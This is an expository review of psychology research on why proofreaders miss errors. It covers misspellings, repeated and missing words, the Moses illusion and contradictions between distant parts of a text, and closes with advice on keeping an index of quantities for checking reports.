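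They also often noticed a nonword at first sight, whereas a wrong word more often needed a second look. On their first visit to a word, people looked longer at nonwords (375 milliseconds) than at wrong words (330). Over all visits combined, they looked longer at wrong words (710 milliseconds against 513), and they went back to 46% of the wrong words but only 28% of the nonwords. A proofreader who reads a report once, without looking back, should therefore miss more wrong words than nonwords.

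Schotter and colleagues gave each group only errors it expected, so the experiments do not show how many wrong words the nonword group would have missed. It would probably have missed many, because its members read quickly and paid no extra attention to how words fitted their sentences. Someone checking a real report also has to look for several kinds of error at once, without feedback and over many pages.

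### Spell checking a whole page

Strukelj and Niehorster compared four ways of reading whole pages of only 146 words. Sixty Swedish speakers read two texts normally, two thoroughly, two by skimming and two while looking for spelling errors. After each text they answered five multiple-choice questions about its content.

Readers checking spelling took about 29% longer than normal readers, nearly as much extra time as thorough readers took. Although they knew that questions about the content would follow, they scored 0.7 points lower out of five than normal readers, about the same loss as skimmers, who took 43% less time. Thorough readers scored 0.35 points higher than normal readers. The readers checking spelling made longer fixations and shorter jumps between them, and the effect of word rarity grew, as in the experiments with single sentences.

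People reading normally spent less time on each word as they moved down the page, but people checking spelling did not. This fits the small losses in the longer proofreading sessions described earlier, although a page of 16 lines is too short to reveal fatigue. The texts contained no spelling errors, so the experiment measured how people search for errors but not how many they find.

Looking for errors does not always harm comprehension. Harris and Perfetti told one group of readers to find as many errors as possible and another to read for content, circling any errors they noticed. Both groups answered 88% of four simple questions correctly, though the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The first group also had to look for missing words, which readers can detect only by following the sentence, so comprehension is more likely to suffer when people check only spelling.

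The instructions had a much clearer effect on detection. Readers who gave priority to errors caught 84% of the misspellings, 54% of the repeated words and 57% of the missing words. Those who read for content caught 71%, 31% and 34%. The figures for content readers are probably too high, because they leave out 14 of the 63 readers, who circled nothing. Someone who reads a report to judge its argument and marks errors along the way is reading much as this group did.

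### Detection rates by type of error

Detection rates for the same type of error vary a great deal between experiments:

| Experiment | Task | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Schotter and colleagues | Single sentences, one type of error, feedback | Nonwords 89%, wrong words 81% |
| Harris and Perfetti | 14 pages, reading for errors and content | Misspellings 83%, missing words 52%, repeated words 48% |
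| Shafto | 350-word passages, seven minutes each | Spelling 76%, grammar 63%, meaning 39% |
| Søby and colleagues | Two texts of 690 to 830 words, skimming | Word order 71%, verb forms 59%, gender agreement 55%, spelling 33% |

Shafto counted an error as found only if the reader also corrected it. Marking the errors helped most with errors of meaning. Readers corrected about 76% of these when they were marked, 37 percentage points more than when they were not. The gains were 19 points for grammar errors and 16 for spelling errors.

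Half of Shafto's readers were between 18 and 24 years old and half between 64 and 79. The younger group corrected 66% of the unmarked errors and the older group 53%. The two groups did about equally well on spelling, but the older readers did worse on grammar and meaning. Shafto attributes this to the attention needed to combine words, though the study did not measure attention directly. The easier passages told stories, while the harder ones came from psychology textbooks. Passage difficulty made no significant difference overall, but the gap between the age groups was clearer in the harder passages.

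The Danish students tested by Søby and colleagues found only 33% of the misspellings, compared with 76% in Shafto's study. The students had at most seven minutes for a text about twice as long as Shafto's, and were told to skim as fast as possible and avoid going back. Most of the misspellings in their text sounded like the correct word, whereas some of Shafto's, such as "suonds" for "sounds", did not.

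Readers miss more errors when the wrong word sounds like the right one. The Danish students noticed 50% of the errors that confused verb forms with the same sound, such as "køre" (to drive) and "kører" (drives), and 68% when the two forms sounded different. Other experiments have found that when the correct word is "male", English readers are more likely to overlook "mail" than "mile". But Harris and Perfetti's misspellings also kept the sound of the correct word, and their readers caught 83%. That figure is slightly too high because it leaves out six of the 80 misspellings, which were ones that very few readers caught. Even so, sound alone cannot explain why the Danish students found so few errors, and the instruction to skim probably explains much of the rest.

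Gaps in the students' knowledge of grammar explain little of why they missed grammar errors. They answered at least 98% of the questions correctly in each part of a grammar quiz, yet missed between 29% and 45% of the grammar errors in the texts. Knowledge matters more for spelling, where 12% of their quiz answers were wrong. The students also tended to overlook the kinds of error that were most common in Danish school essays, perhaps because they had seen them so often. But Danes most often confuse forms that sound alike, so Søby and colleagues could not tell whether the students missed these errors because they were familiar or because the forms sound the same.

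Vocabulary is the best-supported sign of a good proofreader. It correlated with proofreading accuracy at 0.46 in Shafto's study, after controlling for age, and with the detection of misspellings at 0.42 in Harris and Perfetti's. Shafto found no significant correlation between accuracy and the time people spent reading or writing each day. That result is weak evidence about professional proofreaders, who read for errors and not just for content, and all these experiments tested students or other volunteers. Professionals probably know more spellings and allow themselves more time, which should help them catch misspellings. It is less clear that experience helps with small words that readers overlook even when they look straight at them.

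### Repeated, missing and swapped words

Proofreaders miss more errors in function words, such as "the", "to" and "of", than in content words, such as nouns and verbs. Staub and colleagues (2019) measured this with four versions of each test sentence. One was correct, such as "Amanda jumped off the swing and landed on her feet". The others repeated "the", repeated "swing" or left out "the". After each test sentence, people answered whether anything had been wrong with it. The researchers mixed in other sentences with questions about their content, so that people would not treat the task purely as proofreading.

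Readers in one experiment noticed a repeated noun about 90% of the time, a missing "the" 67% of the time and a repeated "the" only 46% of the time. In a similar experiment, Huang and Staub found that people noticed about 86% of swaps between neighbouring words, as in "The boy on sat the school bus". A repeated "the" is also easy to miss when reading aloud. In an experiment by Healy and Zangara, people failed to say both words more than 30% of the time when the text had "the the", but less than 5% of the time when it had "one one". Reading aloud may keep readers' minds on the text, but they can still miss words.

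Skipping words explains only part of why readers miss a repeated "the". Even when people looked directly at both copies, they noticed the repetition just 66% of the time. Mind wandering is an unlikely cause, because readers who missed an error had not sped up, and each sentence was short.

Huang and Staub favour an explanation called *rational inference*. Readers assume that writers make slips and that their own eyes do too, so they look for the most probable sentence behind the one they see. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an intended sentence depends on two things:

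P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

The first term on the right is how likely a writer is to mean that sentence, and the second is how likely it is to end up looking like the one on the page. Writers hardly ever intend "the the", but a reader can easily take in the same "the" twice, once at the edge of vision and again directly, so a single "the" is the more likely interpretation. A repeated noun is harder to explain this way. The theory also fits an experiment by Gibson and colleagues, who found that readers of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often understood it as though "to" came before "the daughter". Readers were much less willing to ignore an extra "to", presumably because writers leave words out more often than they add them.

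According to a competing theory, readers recognise several words at once and can lose track of their order. This could explain why they miss swapped words, but it does not readily explain why they miss omitted words or overlook "the the" much more often than "swing swing".

Eye-tracking results are a problem for the rational inference theory, however. The theory assumes that readers perceive the error and then correct it, which should take time. Yet when people failed to report a repeated "the", researchers found no difference between their eye movements and those of people reading the correct sentence. People probably didn't notice the error and then forget it before answering, either, since those who did report it had slowed down. Huang and Staub suggest that readers sometimes hold two words briefly before fitting either into the sentence, and choose the more sensible arrangement without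 slowing down. There may still be a difference too small for eye tracking to detect, which recordings of brain activity might reveal.

Reading more slowly helps only a little. Adults who read more slowly noticed somewhat more repeated and swapped words, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.34 respectively, the first only marginally significant. Seven- and eight-year-olds read very slowly and seldom skipped the words in question, but they reported only 18% of the repeated "the"s, about as often as they wrongly reported errors in correct sentences. So a proofreader who slowly rereads a report may still overlook missing and repeated small words unless they are checking specifically for them.

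### Familiar text and one's own writing

Experiments have found that people catch errors better in text they already know. In 1983 Levy found that people with limited time caught more misspellings in familiar passages than in new ones. A follow-up, *Proofreading familiar text*, removed a possible flaw in the original design and found that people detected errors faster and more accurately in familiar text. The benefit came from more efficient processing, not from paying less attention to the letters or the meaning. These results conflict with what writers often say, that they can't see their own mistakes, and with the explanation that the effect of predictability suggests, that writers miss errors because they know what comes next.

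Other researchers found instead that familiarity made people miss more errors. They suspected that the materials explained the difference, because they had tested readers on separate sentences from the familiar text, while Levy had used whole passages. How people become familiar with a text also seems to matter. According to Harris and Perfetti's review, people who had typed out a passage later noticed more misspellings in it, but people who had written their own essay from its contents did not.

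Daneman and Stainton reported in 1993 that people proofread their own writing less well than someone else's. Two later eye-tracking experiments did not confirm this. The first showed no such effect. In the second, people studied their own text until it was overly familiar and then did slightly worse on it, but the difference was not significant. Any disadvantage for writers is probably small or depends on conditions that these experiments did not reproduce.

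These results are compatible if familiarity has two opposing effects. It makes a text easier to understand, which leaves more time and attention for spelling, but it also makes each word more predictable, so readers examine it less closely. The benefit of easier understanding should be larger when time is short, as it was for Levy's readers, who had about a minute and a half per passage according to Shafto. People with plenty of time should benefit less, because they can understand even a new text and still check its spelling. Typing a passage also gives people practice with the correct spelling of each word, while writing an essay mainly gives them practice with the ideas.

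Writers may benefit from familiarity without much of this practice, since they remember what they meant more clearly than the words they typed. If so, they should catch more errors after putting a draft aside until they have forgotten its wording. A colleague who read an earlier draft might do better still, because they know the subject but are less sure than the author of what each sentence says.

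Waiting would not help with every error, though. Someone who believes "accomodate" is the correct spelling will still miss it in their own draft a month later, while another reader may notice it at once. Experiments that insert misspellings into a writer's text don't capture this disadvantage, because the writer may know how to spell the words the experimenter changed.

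## Shallow processing of meaning

Readers can also miss an error in a sentence whose spelling and word order are correct, even when they know enough to see that the sentence is false. The classic example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know that Noah took the animals.

Erickson and Mattson first tested this *Moses illusion* in 1981. They warned people that some questions might be faulty and told them to answer "can't say" to those. Four questions contained a wrong name. One, for example, asked what swallowed Joshua instead of Jonah. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, people answered these four questions as if nothing were wrong 52% of the time, although a separate test showed that they knew the right names. The illusion also occurred when people read the questions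 aloud, so it can't be explained by their skipping the name, as readers often skip short words.

People who answer a question containing a wrong name do not seem to be noticing the mistake and politely ignoring it. In 1991 Reder and Kusbit told some people to ignore wrong names and answer the intended question, and told others to say "can't say" to any faulty question. Those who had to report the errors were slower and made more mistakes. If people noticed the errors anyway, reporting them should have been no harder than ignoring them.

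Speckmann and Unkelbach also tested this explanation, using multiple-choice questions that always included a "can't say" option. Students still gave the illusory answer to 49% of the faulty questions. In a second experiment, with 200 Americans online, the rate was 54%, and it fell only to 52% when the researchers counted just the questions for which the participant could later supply the right name.

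### Where to bury the survivors

In 1993 Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of an air crash. Unlike the Moses question, this one requires no knowledge of a particular story, only of what "survivors" means. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, a thesis on such illusions, describes four experiments that varied the wording:

| Experiment | Wording | People who noticed the problem |
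|---|---|---|
| 1 | "survivors" | 60% |
| 1 | "injured", "wounded" or "maimed" | 17.5% |
| 1 | "surviving injured" and similar phrases | 66% |
| 2 | "surviving dead" | 23% |
| 3 | "survivors" of an air crash | 26% to 46% |
| 3 | "survivors" of a bicycle accident | 73% to 93% |
| 4 | "survivors", with no useful detail added | 76% |
| 4 | "survivors who were mostly European" | 49% |
| 4 | "survivors who were mostly unhurt" | 100% |

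The question of where to bury the survivors of an air crash contains an error, because survivors are alive. The word "survivors" states this, while "injured" only implies it. When the phrase was "surviving dead", most people overlooked the contradiction because "dead" fits a burial so well. Burying someone seems less odd after an air crash than after a bicycle accident, because people expect deaths in an air crash more. People also looked less closely at "survivors" when they were told where the survivors came from, which helps in deciding where to bury them. People therefore overlooked words that suited the scene, even when those words made no sense in the sentence.

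Results for nearly the same question varied from 26% to 76% between experiments, so only comparisons within an experiment are reliable. The perfect score for "mostly unhurt" is also hard to interpret, because the phrase may have drawn attention to "survivors" but also gave readers a second reason to object to the burial.

### Good-enough processing

In *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension*, Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002) proposed that people often build only as much of a sentence's meaning as the task seems to need, which psychologists call *good-enough processing*. This challenged traditional theories of language, which assume that readers combine the words of a sentence into a complete and accurate meaning. Ferreira and Patson (2007) compare good-enough processing to the rules of thumb that people use to make decisions without weighing all the information.

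Much of the evidence comes from *garden-path sentences*, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation that they then have to revise. In "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", readers at first take "the baby" to be the person Anna dressed. When they reach "played", they have to reinterpret "the baby" as its subject. That leaves "dressed" without an object, so Anna must have dressed herself. Yet many readers who understand that the baby played in the crib still say afterwards that Anna dressed the baby. They have treated "the baby" as both the object of "dressed" and the subject of "played", which English grammar doesn't allow.

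After "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers can reasonably guess that the man was hunting the deer, because he must have been hunting something. "Anna dressed" requires no such guess, because it already means that she dressed herself. Some people also misread passive sentences such as "The dog was bitten by the man" and say that the dog did the biting.

### Does the reader's purpose set the depth?

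Good-enough processing may explain why readers miss errors. Readers work out only as much meaning as they need for their purpose, which is usually just the gist. If an error leaves the gist intact, they never work out the part of the meaning that it changes.

There is some evidence that purpose affects how deeply people read. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) found that people missed the error in 33% of faulty questions when told to be fast and accurate, but in 18% when told only to be accurate. In another of their experiments, people had to answer the questions and ignore any errors. An unrelated name slowed them at the start of a question but not at the end, perhaps because by then they already knew the answer.

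But readers can't adjust how deeply they read at will. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, told some students only to judge whether each question was faulty, without answering it. These students missed 38% of the errors, and those who also had to answer missed 37%. The first group caught more errors overall, partly because they could not say "don't know", but they also rejected more sound questions and were not reliably better at telling faulty questions from sound ones. This is evidence against the idea that a reader's purpose determines how deeply they process meaning. Even proofreaders, whose whole purpose is to find errors, may keep reading for the gist out of habit.

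The error in the Moses question leaves the gist intact because "two" is still the right number. Anyone answering the survivors problem, however, needs to know whether the people are alive, since survivors are not buried. People missed the problem anyway, so errors may go unnoticed because they fit the scene, not because they are irrelevant to the reader's purpose.

### Three other explanations

According to the *partial-matching* account, which Reder and her colleagues favour, people take in the wrong name but compare the question only loosely with what they remember. Loose comparison is usually sensible, because people rarely encounter a fact worded exactly as they learned it. Moses goes unnoticed because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared.

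The strength of the link between two ideas seems to matter, not the kind of link. In a 1983 experiment by Anderson, people who had learned that "The cat attacked the snake" sometimes agreed, under time pressure, that "A cat is a snake". Van Oostendorp and Kok had people memorise pairs linking a wrong name to an idea from the sentence in which the name would appear. This raised the illusion rate from 17% to 32% for loosely related names, and from 30% to 44% for closely related ones. Studying the true facts beforehand made people faster and better at answering but hardly better at noticing errors. People therefore seem to miss errors because of how they compare the question with the fact, not because they fail to recall the fact.

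Partial matching is compatible with good-enough processing, which explains why readers accept the loose check that partial matching describes. Barton and Sanford explained the survivors problem in a similar way, proposing that people check whether a word suits its role in the scene and look no further if it does.

Readers may instead work out the full meaning and then forget it. This explains the Moses illusion poorly, because Speckmann and Unkelbach's participants gave the wrong answer with the question still in front of them. It fits the garden-path results better, since wrong interpretations can persist even after readers have reanalysed the sentence. A reader may build the correct structure and still remember the first one. Forgetting could also explain the results of *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004), in which people read a short text twice and had to detect a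 word that had changed. How much detail they had kept of a word's meaning depended on whether the sentence drew attention to it. They may never have worked out the details, or they may have forgotten them by the second reading.

The *rational-correction* account extends rational inference, Huang and Staub's explanation for missed repeated words, to errors of meaning. A question about Noah taking animals on the Ark is far more likely than one about Moses doing so, and writing "Moses" for "Noah" is an easy slip, so "two" is a sensible answer to the question the writer probably meant to ask. Writing "Nixon" for "Noah" would be a very odd slip. The account could also cover the sentence about Anna and the baby, because the writer might have left out "it" from "While Anna dressed the baby it played in the crib".

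Reading times give this account some support. Reder and Kusbit found that people spent, if anything, longer on a wrong name they missed than on one they caught, as they might if they were correcting it. But researchers found no slowing when readers missed a repeated word, as in "the the".

But rational readers should also adapt when errors are common. Half of Speckmann and Unkelbach's 40 questions contained a wrong name or other wrong term, and the instructions said that faulty questions could appear. Readers had little reason to assume that "Moses" was a slip, yet they went on answering as if it were. The correction could be automatic, reflecting a lifetime of ordinary reading that 40 questions can't undo. But an automatic correction is hard to tell apart from a loose match, so researchers can't use the experiments to decide between the two accounts. Partial matching has the most direct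 support, because researchers have changed the strength of the match and seen the illusion change with it.

### What reduces the illusion

The next table shows how often people gave the illusory answer with and without various changes. The figures come from Kamas and colleagues, Speckmann and Unkelbach, and Büttner's summary of studies published between 1981 and 2001.

| Change | Illusion rate without it | Illusion rate with it |
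|---|---|---|
| Wrong name comes first ("It was Moses who took two animals ...") | 34% | 9% |
| Wrong name underlined and in capitals, instead of another word | 32% | 13.5% |
| Wrong name in capitals, instead of no word | 34% | 25% |
| Substitute less closely related to the right name | 29% | 16% |
| Instructions to be accurate, not fast and accurate | 33% | 18% |
| Earlier question about what sets the two names apart | 42% | 30% |
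| Payment of up to €12 for correct answers | 48% | 40% |
| Study of the true facts beforehand | 35% | 31% |

Putting the error in focus had the largest effect, but part of the gain came from a more liberal criterion. In one experiment by Kamas and colleagues, capitals raised the share of faulty questions that people rejected from 48% to 62%, but also raised the share of sound questions rejected from 4% to 9%. These averages give a d′ of about 1.7 with and without capitals, while c falls from 0.9 to 0.5. In a second experiment, d′ rises from 1.8 to 2.0. The team used a different measure of sensitivity and found a small gain in both experiments, along with a shift in criterion. The instructions to be accurate also led people to reject more sound questions.

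Asking "What sea did Moses part?" before the question about the Ark reminded people of what distinguishes Moses from Noah. This made them better at telling distorted questions from sound ones, without changing how inclined they were to call a question distorted. A question that applied equally to both men ("What religions study the story of Moses?") made no difference. A proofreader might therefore gain more from knowing how two similar drugs differ than from a general instruction to watch the drug names.

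The benefit of a warning is harder to estimate because most of these experiments warned all participants, so the usual illusion rates of 30% to 50% are the rates after a warning. The 48% and 40% for payment are the highest and lowest figures in an experiment with 315 students, in which the number of fully correct answers did not rise significantly.

Expertise also helps, but only partly. In a 2017 study by Cantor and Marsh, graduate students in biology and history answered questions from both fields. They fell for fewer errors in their own field, but still missed some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined. Under the partial matching account, experts do better because they know more about each item, so two similar items share a smaller proportion of their features.

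Hard-to-read type once seemed to help readers notice errors. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed the Moses question in either black Arial or a grey script. Of the 17 students who saw Arial, 88% answered "two", compared with 53% of the 15 who saw the script. When 60 other students were asked the question about Joshua, the rate fell from 47% to 23%. Song and Schwarz suggested that easy reading makes a question feel familiar, so people trust their first answer. Hard-to-read type also made students doubt correct answers. In the first experiment, the share who correctly named Switzerland as the country famous for cuckoo clocks and pocket knives fell from 88% to 53%.

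The remedy has not held up well. Janoušková, Kocyan and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of font readability on the Moses illusion*, repeated the test with 87 students. With the hard type, 43% reported an error, compared with 37% with the easy type, which was not a significant difference. If the two groups were about equal in size, these figures are compatible with an effect anywhere from a 15-point loss to a 27-point gain. This range excludes the 34-point gain in Song and Schwarz's first experiment but not the 17-point gain in their second.

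The evidence is clearer for reasoning problems, where hard-to-read fonts do not seem to help, despite earlier reports that they did. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015) pooled an original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many problems people solved. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, a record of replications, lists an effect on logic problems of −0.03 standard deviations in a large replication project, compared with 0.64 in the original study. Setting a report in a hard-to-read font before checking it is therefore unlikely to help.

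### From single questions to paragraphs

Most of these experiments used isolated questions, and the researchers chose pairs of words that people easily confuse. When Büttner wrote 40 statements, including "Elephants are the largest aquatic mammals on Earth", people accepted only about 6% of the false ones designed to mislead. Seeing each statement in three versions made errors easier to spot, but the illusion still clearly depends on the choice of words. She also found that illusion sentences differ noticeably from sentences in ordinary writing. A rate of 50% is therefore more relevant to a plausible mix-up between two drugs or two neighbouring countries, and does not apply to every false statement in a report.

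Baker and Wagner (1987) ran the experiment closest to proofreading, in which people underlined false information in short factual paragraphs. One sentence said that bloodletting used rats, when it should have said leeches. Readers caught 80% of the errors in main clauses but 69% of those in subordinate clauses, such as an aside mentioning the rats in a sentence about why people let blood. When "and" joined the two parts of a sentence, readers caught 78% of the errors in one part and 79% in the other, so position in the sentence does not explain the difference. People seem to examine a statement less closely when the grammar presents it as background.

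These losses are smaller than the illusion rates for single questions, probably because the readers were looking for false statements and had no question to answer. But the paragraphs were short, and readers could detect each error from a single sentence, unlike a contradiction between distant pages. In a long report, a false statement in a subordinate clause may also mislead readers who miss it, since people sometimes come to believe what they have read. Someone checking such a report could take each subordinate clause out of its sentence and read it as a separate claim, such as "Bloodletting was generally accomplished with the aid of rats."

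## Contradictions between parts of a text

Anyone who knows about leeches can reject the sentence about rats without reading further. A contradiction is harder to detect because each statement may be believable by itself, so the reader has to compare them. This comparison is part of *comprehension monitoring*, in which readers check whether the text makes sense and whether they understand it.

A reader who doesn't mark a contradiction may not have noticed it. They may instead have noticed something odd and explained it away, for instance by assuming that two different totals describe two different groups. Or they may have recognised the contradiction and said nothing, out of politeness or because it seemed trivial.

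In 1979 Linda Baker gave college students six short passages, each with a misleading connecting word, an unclear reference or an inconsistent fact. According to Baker and Anderson's *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing* (1981), the students identified only 38% of these problems, even after Baker had told them to look for confusing sections and let them reread. Many students had instead dealt with the problems by inferring a missing link, reading the sentence in a different sense or deciding that the confusion was too trivial to resolve.

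### Missed and rated as understood

Much of this research began with children. Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, found that even 12-year-olds accepted essays containing contradictions. In later experiments, she had children repeat the sentences to keep both statements in mind, and warned them that there was a problem. She concluded that to notice an inconsistency, children have to store the information, draw any necessary inferences, hold both statements in working memory and compare them. Third to sixth graders did not do all this spontaneously, even when they were able to.

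Adults, too, often miss contradictions and believe they have understood the text. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) showed 94 students two examples of contradictions, then told them to search for others in short factual texts. The contradictions were always between the last two sentences. Half of the students read single paragraphs, and the other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. All the students then rated their understanding from 1 to 4. The researchers counted a missed contradiction as an *illusion of knowing* if the student had rated the text 3 or 4.

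The wording of the last sentence also varied. In one text, the second-to-last sentence described frequent changes in voters' preferences. One version of the last sentence then mentioned "this stability" in their opinions, as though the reader already knew about it. Another version ended with "thus stabilizing political opinions", which presents the stability as new information. Each cell in the table covers 47 students:

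| Text and wording | Missed the contradiction | Missed it and rated the text as understood |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, as known | 11% | 6% |
| One paragraph, as new | 32% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs, as known | 36% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs, as new | 62% | 51% |

Having more sentences to judge did not seem to make students more reluctant to report a contradiction. When a text had no contradiction, students who read three paragraphs wrongly marked one of its last two sentences 19% of the time, compared with 15% for those who read one paragraph. The three-paragraph group's sensitivity (d′) for these sentences, calculated from the published counts, was about 0.9, half the other group's 1.8. Their illusions were spread across the group rather than concentrated in a few careless students: 18 had none, 23 had one and 6 had two, almost exactly the numbers to expect if everyone ran the same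 risk each time.

Glenberg and colleagues suggest that the phrase "this stability" makes readers look for an earlier mention of stability, and the search exposes the contradiction. When a text presents information as new, readers simply add it to what they already have. This explanation seems to conflict with Baker and Wagner's finding that people miss more false statements in subordinate clauses, which also present information as background. The difference may be that those statements contradicted general knowledge, so searching the paragraph would not have exposed them.

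### Slower reading without noticing

Researchers can also measure whether a contradiction slows reading. In a passage by Albrecht and O'Brien, Mary is a strict vegetarian, but several sentences later she orders a cheeseburger. Readers slow down at the cheeseburger sentence, and often at the next one, compared with readers of a version in which Mary's description fits her order. They must have retrieved the description from memory, since the sentences just before the order don't mention her diet.

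One theory of how this happens, the RI-Val model, assumes three automatic processes. The words of the current sentence activate related information from earlier in the text and from general knowledge. The reader's mind then links the new sentence to this information and checks whether they match. Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, explain that the check compares features loosely, much as in the partial-matching account of the Moses illusion. The check also continues after the reader has moved on, which explains why readers also take longer to read the next sentence.

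Readers can slow down at a contradiction without being aware of it. In *Effects of Inconsistent Information*, 90 students read history passages one sentence at a time and could go back within a paragraph. One passage described all industries as privately owned and, in the next sentence, described the textile industry as government-owned. Students spent 9.2 seconds on the inconsistent sentences and 6.3 seconds on the consistent versions. About a third later failed to identify the inconsistent sentence, even with the paragraph in front of them. Those who had slowed down were no more likely to identify it than those who had not. About 40% identified the problem and said they had noticed it while first reading.

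Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023), in *Text validation*, tested awareness more directly by asking readers to judge whether sentences were consistent. Readers slowed down at contradictions but accepted almost half of the contradictory sentences. When the researchers turned the same sentences into questions, people did about as well on the contradictory items as on the consistent ones, so they had stored the earlier fact and could use it when asked.

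Frick and Schüler repeated the judgement task with 180 people and 20 stories. In one story, two old men watch a card game in the park, and later one of them wants to go back to the chess game. People had to judge every sentence against everything before it. They caught 57% of the contradictions and wrongly rejected about 4% of the equivalent consistent sentences. Adding a picture of the card game made almost no difference (58% with it and 56% without). In two further experiments, a later sentence contradicted a picture, and people missed even more of the contradictions. Someone checking a report may therefore be especially likely to miss a chart that disagrees with the text.

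### How one statement can suppress another

A reader can notice a contradiction only if both statements are active in memory at the same time. Retrieving the earlier statement may not be enough, because one of the two may fade before the reader compares them. Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, gave people brief paragraphs containing contradictory statements, and many did not notice the contradictions. When these people later recalled the text, they often remembered only one of the statements or neither, or had explained the conflict away.

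Otero and Kintsch simulated the results with Kintsch's construction-integration model. In this model, readers first link each new statement to earlier ones and to what they know, without checking whether it all fits together. Linked ideas then strengthen each other and conflicting ones weaken each other until their strengths stop changing.

A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how a statement can disappear. Suppose that the rest of the text gives an earlier statement support s₁ and a later one support s₂, and that each reduces the other's activation by half of its own. The activations settle where

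a₁ = s₁ − 0.5a₂

a₂ = s₂ − 0.5a₁

and neither can fall below zero. If s₁ is 1 and s₂ is 0.8, then a₁ is 0.8 and a₂ is 0.4. Both statements remain active and the reader can compare them. If the reader gives the earlier statement twice as much weight, so that s₁ is 2, the later one drops to zero and there is nothing left to compare.

In the full model, people who miss contradictions read normally but rely too heavily on their overall interpretation of the text or on their prior beliefs. This could explain why people slow down at a contradiction without noticing it, since the two statements compete briefly before one dominates. However, simulating a result shows only that the model can produce it, and other processes might produce it too.

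Memory tests give some support to the idea that readers keep the earlier of two contradictory statements. After the contradictory stories, Frick and Schüler's readers chose the first version (the card game) 66% to 74% of the time, and the later version only 15% to 19%. But the stories gave the first version in a full scene and the later one in a single short sentence. After the history passages with an inconsistent detail, more students answered according to the later sentence (44%) than the earlier one (33%).

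### How much distance matters

Contradictions should be harder to notice when the two statements are far apart, because readers are less likely to still have the earlier one in mind, but there is little evidence for this. Students identified 62% of the inconsistent details in the history passages, where the two statements were in neighbouring sentences. People caught 57% of the contradictions in the stories, where about 70 words of unrelated text separated the statements. In a pilot experiment by Glenberg and colleagues with a 1,600-word text, nobody noticed that a passage near the end contradicted what came before, and 95% were confident that they had understood the text. When interviewed, nobody said they had noticed the contradiction and kept quiet.

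These three results differ in much more than distance. The students could reread the history paragraph before answering, whereas the 1,600-word text contradicted a conclusion that readers had to infer. The main experiment by Glenberg and colleagues also suggests that a longer text can make contradictions harder to notice even when they are in neighbouring sentences. They propose that a longer text gives readers more earlier material to connect a new sentence to, and not all of those connections reveal the conflict.

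### A sample of 420 on page 3 and 240 on page 31

Research reports on contradictions can contain contradictions too. Baker and Anderson gave a second group of students some paragraphs with no inconsistencies. The share who correctly found nothing wrong is 29% on page 27 of their report but 27% in a table on page 39. *The illusion of knowing* mistakenly reverses the effect of wording in a summary paragraph, which describes more illusions when the contradictory information was presented as already known.

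Suppose that a report gives its sample as 420 people on page 3 and 240 on page 31. At 250 words a page, about 7,000 words separate the two numbers, or roughly half an hour of reading. To catch the contradiction from memory, a reader has to do all of the following:

| What the reader must do | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Take in "420" on page 3 | Their mind is wandering, or they skip the number |
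| Store the exact figure | They keep only "a few hundred people", which is enough to follow the argument |
| Retain it until page 31 | They meet dozens of other numbers in between |
| Realise that "240" counts the same people | Page 31 has "respondents" where page 3 had "sample" |
| Bring 420 back to mind | "Sample" appears in many other sentences, so it does not lead back to page 3 |
| Compare the numbers | The digits are the same in a different order, so a loose check may accept them |
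| Reject innocent explanations | They assume that 180 people dropped out |
| Mark the contradiction | They think it is trivial or expect an explanation later |

If a reader managed each of the eight steps 90% of the time, and the steps were independent, they would catch the contradiction only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). 90% is optimistic for some steps, especially remembering one number among dozens for half an hour.

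### What helps

Telling readers that a text contains contradictions has had mixed results. Winograd and Johnston report that Markman and Baker both found that people detected more errors when they were explicitly told to find the problem. Baker and Anderson warned half of their students, but those students did not read more slowly, look back more or notice more inconsistencies than the rest. All the students were expecting questions on the text, so the unwarned students may already have been reading carefully. Glenberg and colleagues warned everyone, and their students still missed up to 62% of the contradictions.

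A general warning also leaves readers to decide what counts as a contradiction. In Baker and Anderson's second group, many students objected to sound paragraphs because of their beliefs about history, for example that early Moslem society had no serfs. These objections may be useful, but they belong in a separate fact check. Under a stricter standard, readers would mark only pairs of statements in the document that cannot both be true, and give the location of both. They would still raise false alarms, but the author could check each report quickly. When Glenberg and colleagues set nearly this standard, students reported contradictions in 17% to 30% of the sound texts.

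Asking a question about each important statement may work better, because Singer and colleagues found that people could use an earlier fact when a question called for it. A checker who reaches page 31 could ask "How many people were in the sample?" before accepting 240. This should help when the reader still remembers the answer, as in a short story, but less when the answer appeared 28 pages earlier.

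Skilled readers sometimes plan ahead for information they will need. Baker (1989), in *Metacognition, Comprehension Monitoring, and the Adult Reader*, describes a study by Bereiter and Bird in which graduate students and other adults thought aloud as they read. When something was missing or unclear, they set up mental "watchers" for it later in the text. A written index serves the same purpose without relying on memory. The checker lists each quantity as it appears, with its value, its page and exactly what it counts, and checks that entry whenever the quantity appears again.

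In the sample-size example, an index would take over storing the number, retaining it, recalling it and comparing it with the new one. If those four steps never failed and the other four each still succeeded 90% of the time, the reader would catch the contradiction 66% of the time. An index also reduces the number of comparisons. A report with 150 quantities has 11,175 possible pairs, but an index needs only 150 entries and one lookup for each. None of these experiments tested an index, so its benefit is an inference from the steps.

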